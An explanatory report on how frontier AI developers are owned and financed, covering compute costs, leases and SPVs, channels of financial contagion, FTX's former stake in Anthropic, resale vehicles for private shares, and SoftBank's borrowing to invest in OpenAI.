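# Hidden ownership, debt and financial contagion at frontier AI developers

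## How frontier AI developers are owned and financed, and how a loss can spread

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Their work takes far more money up front than most of them have, so they raise it from chip makers, cloud companies, state investment funds, indebted holding companies and private lenders. A loss at one firm can spread to others through ownership, debt, contracts, guarantees or falling asset prices, which is called contagion. How far losses could spread to or from a frontier developer depends on who owns what and who has promised to pay whom, and outsiders can see only part of that.

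### Why the models need outside money

Most of the cost is for computing, which includes chips, the buildings that house them and electricity. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a training campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power connection and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. In *The finances of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a data centre five times that size costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The two estimates roughly agree, and in both, nearly all the money is due before the first customer pays. The key components of the computing equipment also have a useful life of only four to six years, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's in *Hyperscalers' reported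 AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026).

Computing took about 70 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports and calls somewhat speculative. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it took roughly 60 percent. Epoch AI found that the training runs that produce finished models are a small share of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier developers also have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

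Operating losses explain only part of AI developers' need for outside money. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Timing is the harder problem. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much their customers will use. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) adds that delivery is also uncertain. A developer loses sales if chips arrive late, and pays for idle machines if they arrive on time but demand is weak.

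Cloud partners own almost all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Many of these partners are hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Others are neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of the five hyperscalers named here would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to fund further growth from savings or loans, or have another company take the spending onto its balance sheet.

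### The forms the money takes

A share is a portion of ownership in a company. Someone who buys newly issued shares gives the company cash, which they normally cannot demand back, in return for a claim on future profits and usually a vote. If the company fails, shareholders are last in line to be paid. Someone who buys existing shares from an employee or an earlier investor pays the seller, and the company receives nothing. A shareholder's voting power can differ from their claim on profits. For example, Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A cross-holding is a stake that one company in a linked group holds in another, and it makes the value of each depend partly on the other.

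A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares later, often when the company next sells shares or lists on a stock exchange. If the company's value rises, the shares it will owe the noteholders become worth more, and its accounts record the increase as a loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and The Indian Express attributes $72.4 billion of it to this kind of adjustment, which used no cash.

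Ordinary loans have a repayment date, and the lender can usually seize the collateral if the borrower misses it. When several lenders share collateral, senior lenders collect first and junior lenders, who charge more interest, take what remains. Companies with large debts usually refinance, taking out a new loan to pay off the old one, rather than saving up to repay it. The money comes from banks, bond markets and private credit, which means loans negotiated directly with funds and insurers. A margin loan is secured on shares, and the borrower may have to add collateral or repay if the shares fall in value.

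Some borrowers' default risk also has a market price. A credit default swap (CDS) pays out if a borrower defaults. If protection costs a fraction *s* of the insured sum each year, and lenders expect to recover a fraction *R* of their money after a default, the price implies a yearly chance of default of roughly *s* / (1 − *R*). For example, a price of 3 percent with a recovery of 40 percent implies a chance of about 5 percent a year. This probably overstates the true chance a little, because sellers of protection charge extra for carrying the risk.

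Lenders have found developers hard to judge. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that in March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and that both were in effect relying on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the time Anthropic's prospectus became public in October, its bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

A lease lets a company use a building or a set of chips without buying it. The owner is often a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity set up to hold particular assets and the debt or shares that finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement at Lake Mariner, a data-centre site. Project companies sponsored by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent to construct the buildings. Fluidstack will rent them for an initial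 ten years, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. In return for rights to buy TeraWulf shares, Google has agreed to cover missed rent or help repay the debt, within limits, if Fluidstack defaults. The rent repays the lenders, who provided most of the money before the buildings existed.

A supplier can borrow against a developer's long-term purchase commitments, though the developer receives no cash from them. The strictest commitments are take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. About 80 percent of the computing commitments in Anthropic's early draft prospectus were take-or-pay or otherwise non-cancellable. A company's off-balance-sheet obligations are the leases, purchase commitments and guarantees it has signed but does not report as debt.

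Several of these forms can combine into circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) traces the pattern to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which became a key customer for Microsoft's cloud. Such a deal can make business sense for both sides, but it makes the supplier's sales and the value of its investment depend on the same customer.

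### Three kinds of opacity

An outsider may not know who ultimately owns a company, how much it owes, or who would bear the loss if it stopped paying. They may also know one of these without knowing the others. Everyone knows that a state owns a sovereign fund, for example, but the fund's borrowing may be secret. The table shows what US rules and ordinary practice let an outsider see as of December 2026. A private fund here is a pool of money that a manager invests for institutions and wealthy people.

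| | Who ultimately owns it | How much it owes | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Holders of more than 5 percent of the voting shares must identify themselves publicly; the investors behind a fund often stay unnamed | Quarterly accounts, with notes on leases and purchase commitments | Notes on material guarantees, often with a maximum but without the full contract |
| Private company | No public register of shareholders | Usually nothing until it files a prospectus | Usually nothing, unless a listed partner reports its own side of the deal |
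| Private fund | The manager is public, the investors are not | A confidential report to regulators | The fund's own investors, whose names are not public |
| Sovereign fund | The state, though not always who within it decides | Whatever the fund chooses to publish, and more if it sells bonds | The state in the end, though pledges of the fund's shares may not appear anywhere |

The United States has recently reduced how much companies must disclose about their ownership. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that American companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and that it will delete the data it holds on US persons. The rule took effect on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements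 for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Foreign companies that register in the country must still report their foreign owners. The change doesn't affect what investors and journalists can see, because the register was never public, but investigators lose a tool they could have used to find out who is behind a shell company holding a developer's shares.

Sovereign funds vary widely in how much they disclose. Norway's publishes every holding. The Santiago Principles, a voluntary code that a group of state funds agreed to in 2008, recommend openness about a fund's purpose, governance and general finances, but don't call for a list of its investments. A state fund that buys more than 5 percent of a listed American company has to report the stake like any other investor, but no such rule covers its stake in a private developer.

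A listed company's debts are the easiest to find, but even its accounts can leave out a lot. Meta, for example, sold 80 percent of its Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana to funds of the private-credit firm Blue Owl, and the resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the campus from 2029, for four years at first, with options to renew for up to twenty. To reassure the lenders, it gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset sells for less than an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If Meta left the whole campus while the amount was still $28 billion and the campus was worth $20 billion, Meta would owe up to $8 billion.

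None of this appears as a liability in Meta's accounts for 2025. Moody's explains that the first four years of rent, some $12.3 billion, stay off the balance sheet until the lease begins. Later years count only if renewal is "reasonably certain", a threshold that Moody's puts above 70 percent, and the guarantee counts only if a payout is "probable". A company that thinks it will probably renew, but is not reasonably certain to, can therefore leave out both the later rent and the guarantee. Meta could avoid both liabilities if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed amount, so Van Nieuwerburgh slightly overstates the case when he writes that one of the two is certain to materialise. But he is right that Meta's reported debt understates what it has taken on, and that the arrangement costs it more than $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the bond.

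Officials know about the problem. An accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has warned that a single data-centre deal can fall under several accounting rules at once, Bloomberg Tax reported. The body that sets US accounting standards began researching data-centre investment and private credit in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026). Meanwhile, the SEC (2026) has proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead of every three. The law firm A&O Shearman expected the SEC to finalise its main disclosure proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

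Outsiders have to piece together a private company's obligations from what its counterparties disclose. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Cape Fear Advisors did this in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, using the filings of companies Anthropic had dealt with. A payment of $1.25 billion a month appeared in SpaceX's prospectus. A deal with the neocloud CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings. A prospectus can also be incomplete at first. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that the version Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 left the total of its commitments blank. An amended version later supplied the figure.

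To work out who would take a loss, an outsider needs to know the terms of the contract and who the lenders are, as well as the size of the debt. Hyperion's owners put in roughly $3 billion against the $27 billion of debt, so a 10 percent fall in the value of the campus would wipe out their stake on paper. As long as Meta keeps renting, the lenders are safe whatever the campus is worth. If Meta leaves, it must cover much of the shortfall under the guarantee. If Meta could not pay, or if the conditions of the guarantee were not met, the lenders would bear the shortfall.

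Many of the lenders are private funds, whose managers report confidentially to American regulators on Form PF. In April 2026, the SEC (2026) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed reducing these reporting requirements. According to Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*, the main change would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion in private funds under management. The biggest lenders to AI projects would still be well above the threshold, but the public would still not see their filings.

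### Six ways a loss can travel

Losses can pass from one firm to another through six channels. The examples are invented.

1. A fall in the value of a stake. No cash moves, but the holder is poorer on paper, which can limit what it is able to borrow or willing to invest. *An insurer that paid $5 billion for shares in a developer has to value them at $2 billion after the next funding round, and it drops a planned loan to an unrelated data-centre builder.*

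2. A margin call, the lender's demand for more collateral or early repayment when shares pledged for a loan fall. It can arrive within days. *A holding company has borrowed $40 billion against shares worth $100 billion, the shares drop to $80 billion, and the bank, which allows loans of up to 40 percent of their value, demands $8 billion by Friday.*

3. A refusal to refinance. This can bring down a company that has never missed a payment, because a large debt falls due on a fixed date whether or not new lenders are in the mood. *A neocloud with plenty of customers cannot replace a $3 billion loan that expires in March, and its creditors shut down the cluster on which a developer was training its next model.*

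4. A customer's default. The supplier loses income that it had already counted on, and perhaps already borrowed against. *A developer stops paying $500 million a month for computing, and its cloud provider then misses the rent on the building.*

5. A called guarantee, one on which the beneficiary demands payment. The danger is greatest if the guarantor is also a supplier, since the bill arrives just as its own sales weaken. *A chip maker has to pay $6 billion towards a developer's abandoned lease in the same quarter in which the developer cancels its orders for chips.*

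6. A forced sale of chips or shares. A seller who cannot wait has to accept a low price, and everyone who holds the same asset may then have to value it at that price. *The lenders to a failed data-centre company auction 100,000 used chips in a week, and the price falls so far that a second lender, with the same chips as collateral, demands more security from a healthy borrower.*

The channels can reinforce one another. For example, when a stake loses value, the loss can trigger a margin call, the borrower sells shares to meet it, and the sale lowers the stake's value again. Debt drives this loop, because a shareholder who has not borrowed can hold their shares through a bad year.

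### Shocks that reach a developer and shocks that start at one

Financial trouble at an investor, lender or landlord can spread to a developer. If an investor goes bankrupt, the developer keeps the cash it has already received for its shares, but any instalments still promised may stop arriving. The investor's creditors may also sell its stake cheaply, which gives the developer new shareholders and makes its next sale of shares harder. The most direct route is through computing, because others own nearly all the machines. A developer with money in the bank could still lose access to them if the owner failed.

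A shock that starts at a developer spreads to its partners through missed payments, unused capacity and a falling share price, and it can hit the same partner several times. Google and Amazon, for example, each own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" from such ties if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Van Nieuwerburgh points out a further risk to landlords. Hyperscalers own part of their data-centre space and rent the rest, so in a slump they may move work into their own buildings and give up the rented ones.

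Two analysts whom DW interviewed in August 2026 were less worried. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments and Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING argued that the largest companies in the web have the cash and credit to absorb a failure. That is reasonable for Microsoft or Alphabet, but less so for a neocloud or an SPV that has borrowed most of its value. Tan saw a bigger danger in rising interest rates, which would hurt every AI company whose profits lie far in the future. This would be a common shock, which hits many firms at once without passing from one to the next. A common shock can look like contagion from outside, and telling the two apart requires finding a payment, contract or sale that links one firm's loss to another's.

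### The decisions that money could affect

A safety-relevant decision is a developer's choice about testing, releasing, pausing or securing models, or about safety staff, safety computing power and who controls the company. Whether financial pressure in fact changes any of these choices is a separate question. Each has a price, though, so each is a place where pressure could act:

- How long to test a finished model, and how much access to give outside evaluators. Every week of testing is a week without sales from that model.
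- When to release a model, to which customers and with what restrictions.
- Whether to delay or pause training. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that it held back the training of a powerful model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. Under a take-or-pay contract the reserved chips cost the same during a pause.
- How much to spend on protecting models from theft and misuse.
- How many safety researchers to employ, and whether to keep them when the company cuts costs.
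- What share of computing to give to safety research, at times when paying customers are running into usage limits.
- Who controls the company: which shares carry votes, who appoints the directors, and what rights a new investor or lender can demand in exchange for money that the developer urgently needs.

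## FTX's stake in Anthropic and the vehicles that resell private shares

The simplest way for outside trouble to reach a developer is through an investor's bankruptcy, which happened to Anthropic early in its history. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, it and its trading affiliate, Alameda Research, owned more than a tenth of Anthropic. A court-supervised estate took over the shares and in 2024 sold them to investors that the estate had found itself.

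### How customers' money reached Anthropic

FTX and Alameda invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 for roughly 13.56 percent of its shares, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). That price values Anthropic at about $3.7 billion. Anthropic then sold new shares to others, and by early 2024 FTX's stake had shrunk to 7.84 percent, according to court documents cited in Rajesh's *Anthropic envisage une liste de fonds souverains pour acquérir la participation*.

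Much of the money belonged to FTX's customers. A run on deposits revealed an $8 billion shortfall in their accounts, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent the missing money on luxury property, political donations and start-ups such as Anthropic, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later. He still argues that FTX could have repaid everyone, and he cited the Anthropic stake in an appeal to the Supreme Court in September 2026. But the stake's success does not mean he had any right to buy it, and the judge who sentenced him to 25 years compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins.

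Outsiders could not tell what control FTX's shares in Anthropic carried. In a November 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one commenter estimated that FTX and the other investors in the same funding round held about 14 percent of the company, and asked whether a new owner would get a board seat. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* that Series B shares, the class FTX had bought, carried no votes.

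Anthropic changed its governance while the estate held FTX's shares. When it closed its next funding round, in 2023, it amended its charter to create a class of shares for a new trust and gave the trust the power to elect and remove some of the directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. If FTX's shares had carried votes, a manager whose duty was to FTX's creditors could have used a large block of votes for or against the change.

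### The sale

The estate tried to sell the stake in June 2023 and failed, according to CoinDesk (2024). It returned to court in February 2024, by which time Amazon and Google had agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic. Some FTX customers objected because they worried about their rights once the shares were sold. The estate resolved the objection by adding language on creditors' rights to the court's order, Coinlive reports, and the estate's lawyer compared the sale to putting the money in the bank. Judge John Dorsey then approved the plan, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

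In March the estate sold about 29.5 million shares for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that it filed the terms on 22 March and gave objectors until 1 April. The estate sold the remaining 15 million or so in May and June for a little over $450 million. Both batches sold for about $30 a share, for a total of $1.34 billion.

Two dozen institutions bought the first batch. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, paid $500 million for 16,664,167 shares. It belongs to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, and funds run by Fidelity also bought shares. Minfin lists the investment firm G Squared as another buyer.

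Anthropic would not accept Saudi money. Its executives cited national security, according to an unnamed source in a CNBC report that The Block relayed. The founders could reject proposed investors but took no part in finding them, according to The Decoder. It remains unclear why Anthropic would accept an Abu Dhabi state company but not a Saudi one, since neither Anthropic nor FTX immediately answered Reuters' questions at the time.

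At the closing price on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, the same shares would have been worth $43.3 billion, 32 times what the estate received. Minfin takes this calculation from the crypto news site Decrypt, and it works only if each share sold in 2024 has since become ten. The estate could hardly have waited, because it owed people money, and a block that size would have been hard to sell at the quoted price. Under the repayment plan that the court approved in October 2024, creditors were due $14.7 billion to $16.5 billion, of which the Anthropic shares supplied 8 or 9 percent. Most customers were due at least 118 percent of their claims, though those claims were based on the low coin prices of November 2022.

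### What reached Anthropic

For about nineteen months, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders was an estate that had to sell its shares, with no certainty about when or to whom. New investors had to allow for that, and Anthropic ended up with shareholders it had not recruited. The uncertainty does not seem to have deterred the largest investors. By TIME's count, Anthropic raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google. There is also no sign that Anthropic lost control of the company.

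Nobody could demand repayment of the $500 million, because FTX had bought shares rather than lent money. A bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover payments that a company made before it failed, but American law protects a recipient who acted in good faith and gave fair value in return. Anthropic had given shares, which turned out to be worth far more than FTX paid.

FTX's collapse was an easy test of contagion for Anthropic because FTX had already paid for its shares, the shares had no votes, FTX supplied no computing, and Anthropic's value was rising. A developer can survive the failure of a shareholder like this more or less unharmed, at least in a boom, but the failure of a lender or a landlord could do more harm.

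### The grants that FTX could not honour

FTX's failure did far more damage to people who had accepted its money as gifts. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which had AI safety as one of its main causes. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to grants and investments.

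On 10 November 2022 the fund's whole team resigned, warning in a public letter that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had budgeted for the money had to look elsewhere at once, as did those that had hoped to apply. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder of such work, invited applications from stranded grantees but paused most new commitments in the area while it reconsidered how much its own money should cover.

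Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. A bankruptcy estate can try to recover what an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it failed, and a charity usually cannot argue, as Anthropic could, that it gave something of equal value in return. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to help it find out what had happened to $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

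Anthropic kept the $500 million FTX had paid for its shares, while the non-profits had to find new funders and some also needed lawyers. Any harm FTX's collapse did to AI safety fell mostly on organisations outside the frontier developers, which were far less able to absorb it than the developers were.

### How an SPV sells a claim on a share

Because a court supervised the sale of FTX's shares, the public learned how many there were, what they cost and who the main buyers were. Ordinary resales of private shares create no such public record. Employees and early investors sell in what Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) describes as a booming and largely unregulated market. By May 2026, prices there valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, according to the newsletter OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's Warning to "Investors"*, well above the $965 billion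 valuation in the company's own funding round that month. Few holders wanted to sell, and middlemen stepped in. More than a dozen founders and investors complained to Business Insider about a flood of cold pitches for stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Futurism reported.

The standard product is a stake in an SPV. An organiser sets up a company, collects money from investors and buys shares from an existing holder. The SPV then appears on the developer's shareholder list as a single holder, however many investors it has. For example, Gracia Group's *Anthropic* (2026), a broker's listing from March 2026, advertised a bid for 8,132 preferred shares through an SPV on Anthropic's shareholder list, at $313 each before costs and $300.48 after. The higher price was 21 percent above what investors had paid in Anthropic's last funding round.

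An organiser who cannot get onto that list can buy into an SPV that is already on it, or into an SPV that has bought into another SPV. At the end of May 2026, Gracia Group was advertising a bid of up to $5 million for Anthropic exposure through a "2-Layer SPV", without stating a price.

Each layer can charge a fee and take carry, a cut of any profit. The News International's *Investors keep pooling money to buy Anthropic shares despite ban* describes an SPV that got access to Anthropic's shares through another investor and charged a 10 percent management fee plus 10 percent carry. An ordinary venture fund charges a fee of about 2 percent and carry of about 20 percent. If two layers each deduct a 10 percent fee at the start, only $81,000 of an investor's $100,000 goes into shares. Those shares must rise by about 23 percent for the investor to break even, even before any carry.

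Other vehicles sign forward contracts instead of buying the shares. An employee or fund promises to hand over shares, or their cash value, at a later date, such as after a stock-market listing. Until then, the developer's records still list the authorised holder. Such side agreements are nearly impossible for companies to police, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). The buyer has to trust the holder to stay honest and solvent until delivery.

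Tokenised shares add another layer between the investor and the company. The investor holds a blockchain token that represents an interest in shares, an SPV or a contract. In mid-2025 the broker Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI and said its own interest in an SPV backed them. OpenAI said publicly that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved any transfer.

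In all these cases, the buyer legally owns a claim on the organiser's vehicle, or on whoever signed the contract. The buyer has no vote at the developer, no right to see its accounts and no standing as a shareholder. If everyone in the chain is honest and solvent, the buyer still gets most of the gain. But the buyer may find out that an SPV two levels down never had the shares only when the developer lists and the shares don't arrive. Kelly Rodriques, the head of the trading platform Forge Global, told The News International that extra layers also hide the transactions from Anthropic. Forge had its own business to protect, and by May Anthropic had put it on a list of unauthorised sellers.

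### Void on paper

In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. The restriction covers SPV interests, tokens and forward contracts, and violating it could invalidate the underlying shares. It also covers pledges, so a shareholder needs permission to use OpenAI shares as collateral for a loan.

Anthropic (2026) went further. It does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock, and it treats any transfer without board approval as void. In May it added eight firms to its warning, Quartz (2026) reported: Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama, Lionheart Ventures, Hiive, Forge Global, Sydecar and Upmarket. According to The Next Web, listed funds that had advertised exposure to Anthropic fell sharply, and brokers hurried to work out what they held. Hiive and Forge objected that they handle only issuer-approved transfers.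 Anthropic soon cut the list to four firms and by August to one, Unicorns Exchange, but cautioned that removing a firm did not mean approving what it sold.

In those few weeks, losses spread from a developer even though no one had defaulted. A few sentences on Anthropic's website lowered the value of funds it had no dealings with, because investors had never been sure what those funds owned.

It is less clear how far the warnings would hold up in court. OnlyCFO stresses that a void transfer, unlike a voidable one, never legally happened, so later approval cannot make it valid. In the newsletter's hypothetical example, an investor whose $100,000 has grown to $5 million gets back at most the original sum. The seller, who broke the rules but is still the registered owner, would presumably keep the gain, which gives dishonest sellers a reason to welcome the company's strictness. Axios notes that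 under Delaware law, a restriction that a company adds after someone has acquired shares does not bind that holder without their agreement. Axios also expected little enforcement, because a legal fight with small investors could have delayed Anthropic's stock-market listing.

The resale market also weakens the control that Anthropic used in 2024. Even if a company blocks a Saudi fund from buying registered shares, it cannot easily stop the fund from buying the profits on those shares through a side contract with an approved holder. Such a contract would carry no votes and no access to the company's secrets, which limits the danger. But it would give a financial interest in Anthropic to a party the company had refused on security grounds, and Anthropic might never learn of it.

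### What the public filings reveal

Axios notes that some of these SPVs are on file with the SEC, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. An issuer that sells securities privately under the usual exemptions must file a Form D with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form is public and gives the issuer's name and address, its managers and promoters, the size of the offering, the amount sold, the number of investors and any sales commissions.

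Form D does not name an SPV's investors or require the SPV to disclose which developer's shares it plans to buy, at what price, or through how many other vehicles. Issuers once had to identify anyone who owned 10 percent or more of a class of their shares, but the SEC dropped that requirement in 2008. The agency does not vet the form's contents before publishing them. An SPV that holds real Anthropic shares could therefore file nearly the same form as one that holds a doubtful promise from another SPV.

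Pooling investors also affects when a developer must disclose its finances. In general, a private company must register with the SEC and publish accounts once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. An SPV normally counts as one shareholder, even if it has hundreds of investors.

Beneficial-ownership law would not have filled these gaps even before the Treasury exempted American companies, provisionally in March 2025 and permanently in 2026. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required companies to report only people who had substantial control over them or owned at least 25 percent. If a hundred people had each put 1 percent of the money into an SPV, it would have had to report its organiser but none of those investors. Since the exemption, an SPV formed in Delaware does not have to report its organiser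 either.

A stock-market listing only partly reveals who owns a company. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, investors who expected large allocations were reselling parts of those allocations at a premium of 3 to 5 percent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. The prospectus identified only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports, and did not name holders of less than 5 percent who were not selling. If Mubadala has kept every share it bought from FTX, it owns a little over 1 percent of Anthropic. That purchase is public because FTX was bankrupt and needed a judge's permission to sell.

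## SoftBank's borrowing to invest in OpenAI

FTX's bankruptcy did little damage to Anthropic, partly because FTX had already paid for its shares. OpenAI was more exposed to SoftBank Group than Anthropic had been to FTX. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that Masayoshi Son founded and runs, promised OpenAI tens of billions of dollars in instalments and borrowed much of the money. From early 2025 until October 2026, OpenAI was therefore relying on payments that depended on SoftBank's lenders.

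### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the board. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

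In a funding round in early 2026, OpenAI agreed to sell $122 billion of new stock at a price that valued the existing company at $730 billion, so each earlier holder's percentage shrank by about a seventh. If the foundation and Microsoft bought little in the round and sold nothing, the foundation now owns roughly 22 percent and Microsoft 23 percent. SoftBank owns about 13 percent, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). That leaves about 42 percent for employees and other holders, including Amazon and Nvidia, which also joined the round. SoftBank's figure leaves out the foundation's warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. If the foundation uses them, everyone else's percentage will fall again.

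SoftBank invested its first $500 million in 2024 and then bought shares from employees, which brought OpenAI no cash. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. It paid $7.5 billion that April and $22.5 billion in December, and co-investors supplied the rest. In February 2026 it committed another $30 billion, in three payments of $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*.

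By March 2026 SoftBank had spent $34.6 billion on OpenAI and valued its stake at $79.6 billion. The valuation was based on the price in OpenAI's new funding round, and SoftBank was providing a quarter of the money in that round. Other large investors paid the same price, so SoftBank did not set it alone. But its new investment helped support the value of its earlier ones, and that value helped it borrow.

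### Where the money came from

SoftBank began by selling shares. It sold its whole stake in Nvidia in October 2025 and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold shares in the American phone company T-Mobile. Those sales were not enough, and the group took on another $27 billion of debt in the last three months of 2025, Narioka and Brown reported in *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*.

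SoftBank used a bridge loan for the 2026 payments, which is a short-term loan that the borrower intends to replace with longer-term funding. The facility was for $40 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, finance chief Yoshimitsu Goto explains that the best time to sell or borrow against a holding is rarely when a new investment has to be paid for. The bridge loan covers that gap, but it had to be repaid by March 2027.

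SoftBank replaced the bridge loan between July and September 2026. It raised a record $56.5 billion that quarter, Observer reports. This included an $11.9 billion term loan and $4.2 billion borrowed against the holdings of Vision Fund 2, the SoftBank fund that owns the OpenAI shares, as well as the items in the table below.

SoftBank's largest margin loan is secured on shares in Arm, the British chip designer it controls. *Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits on OpenAI Gains* reports that this loan grew from $13.5 billion to $20 billion in late 2025, while borrowing against SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecoms business, rose by half. A newer loan is backed by SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, so it depends on OpenAI's value. Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake* names the lenders.

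| Source of money | Amount | Date | Lenders or buyers | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Nvidia shares (Jiji Press) | $5.8 billion | October 2025 | Market | None |
| Sale of T-Mobile shares (Narioka and Brown) | Over $3.5 billion | October to December 2025 | Market | None |
| Bridge loan (Observer) | $30 billion drawn of $40 billion | March 2026; repaid by 15 September | More than 30 institutions | None |
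| Arm margin loan (Observer) | $25 billion | Enlarged in September 2026; due September 2028 | At least 25 institutions | Arm shares |
| SoftBank Corp. margin loan (*Softbank Posts 4th Straight Quarterly Profits*) | ¥1.2 trillion ($7.4 billion) | Enlarged in late 2025 | At least 25 institutions | SoftBank Corp. shares |
| Loan tied to OpenAI's value (Mint) | $10 billion | August 2026, for two years | Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Apollo, Sumitomo Mitsui | Cash, plus SoftBank's guarantee |
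| Advance payments on Intel shares (Observer) | $7.4 billion | July to September 2026 | Not named | Intel shares |
| Bonds (Observer) | $18 billion | July to September 2026 | Bond investors | None |

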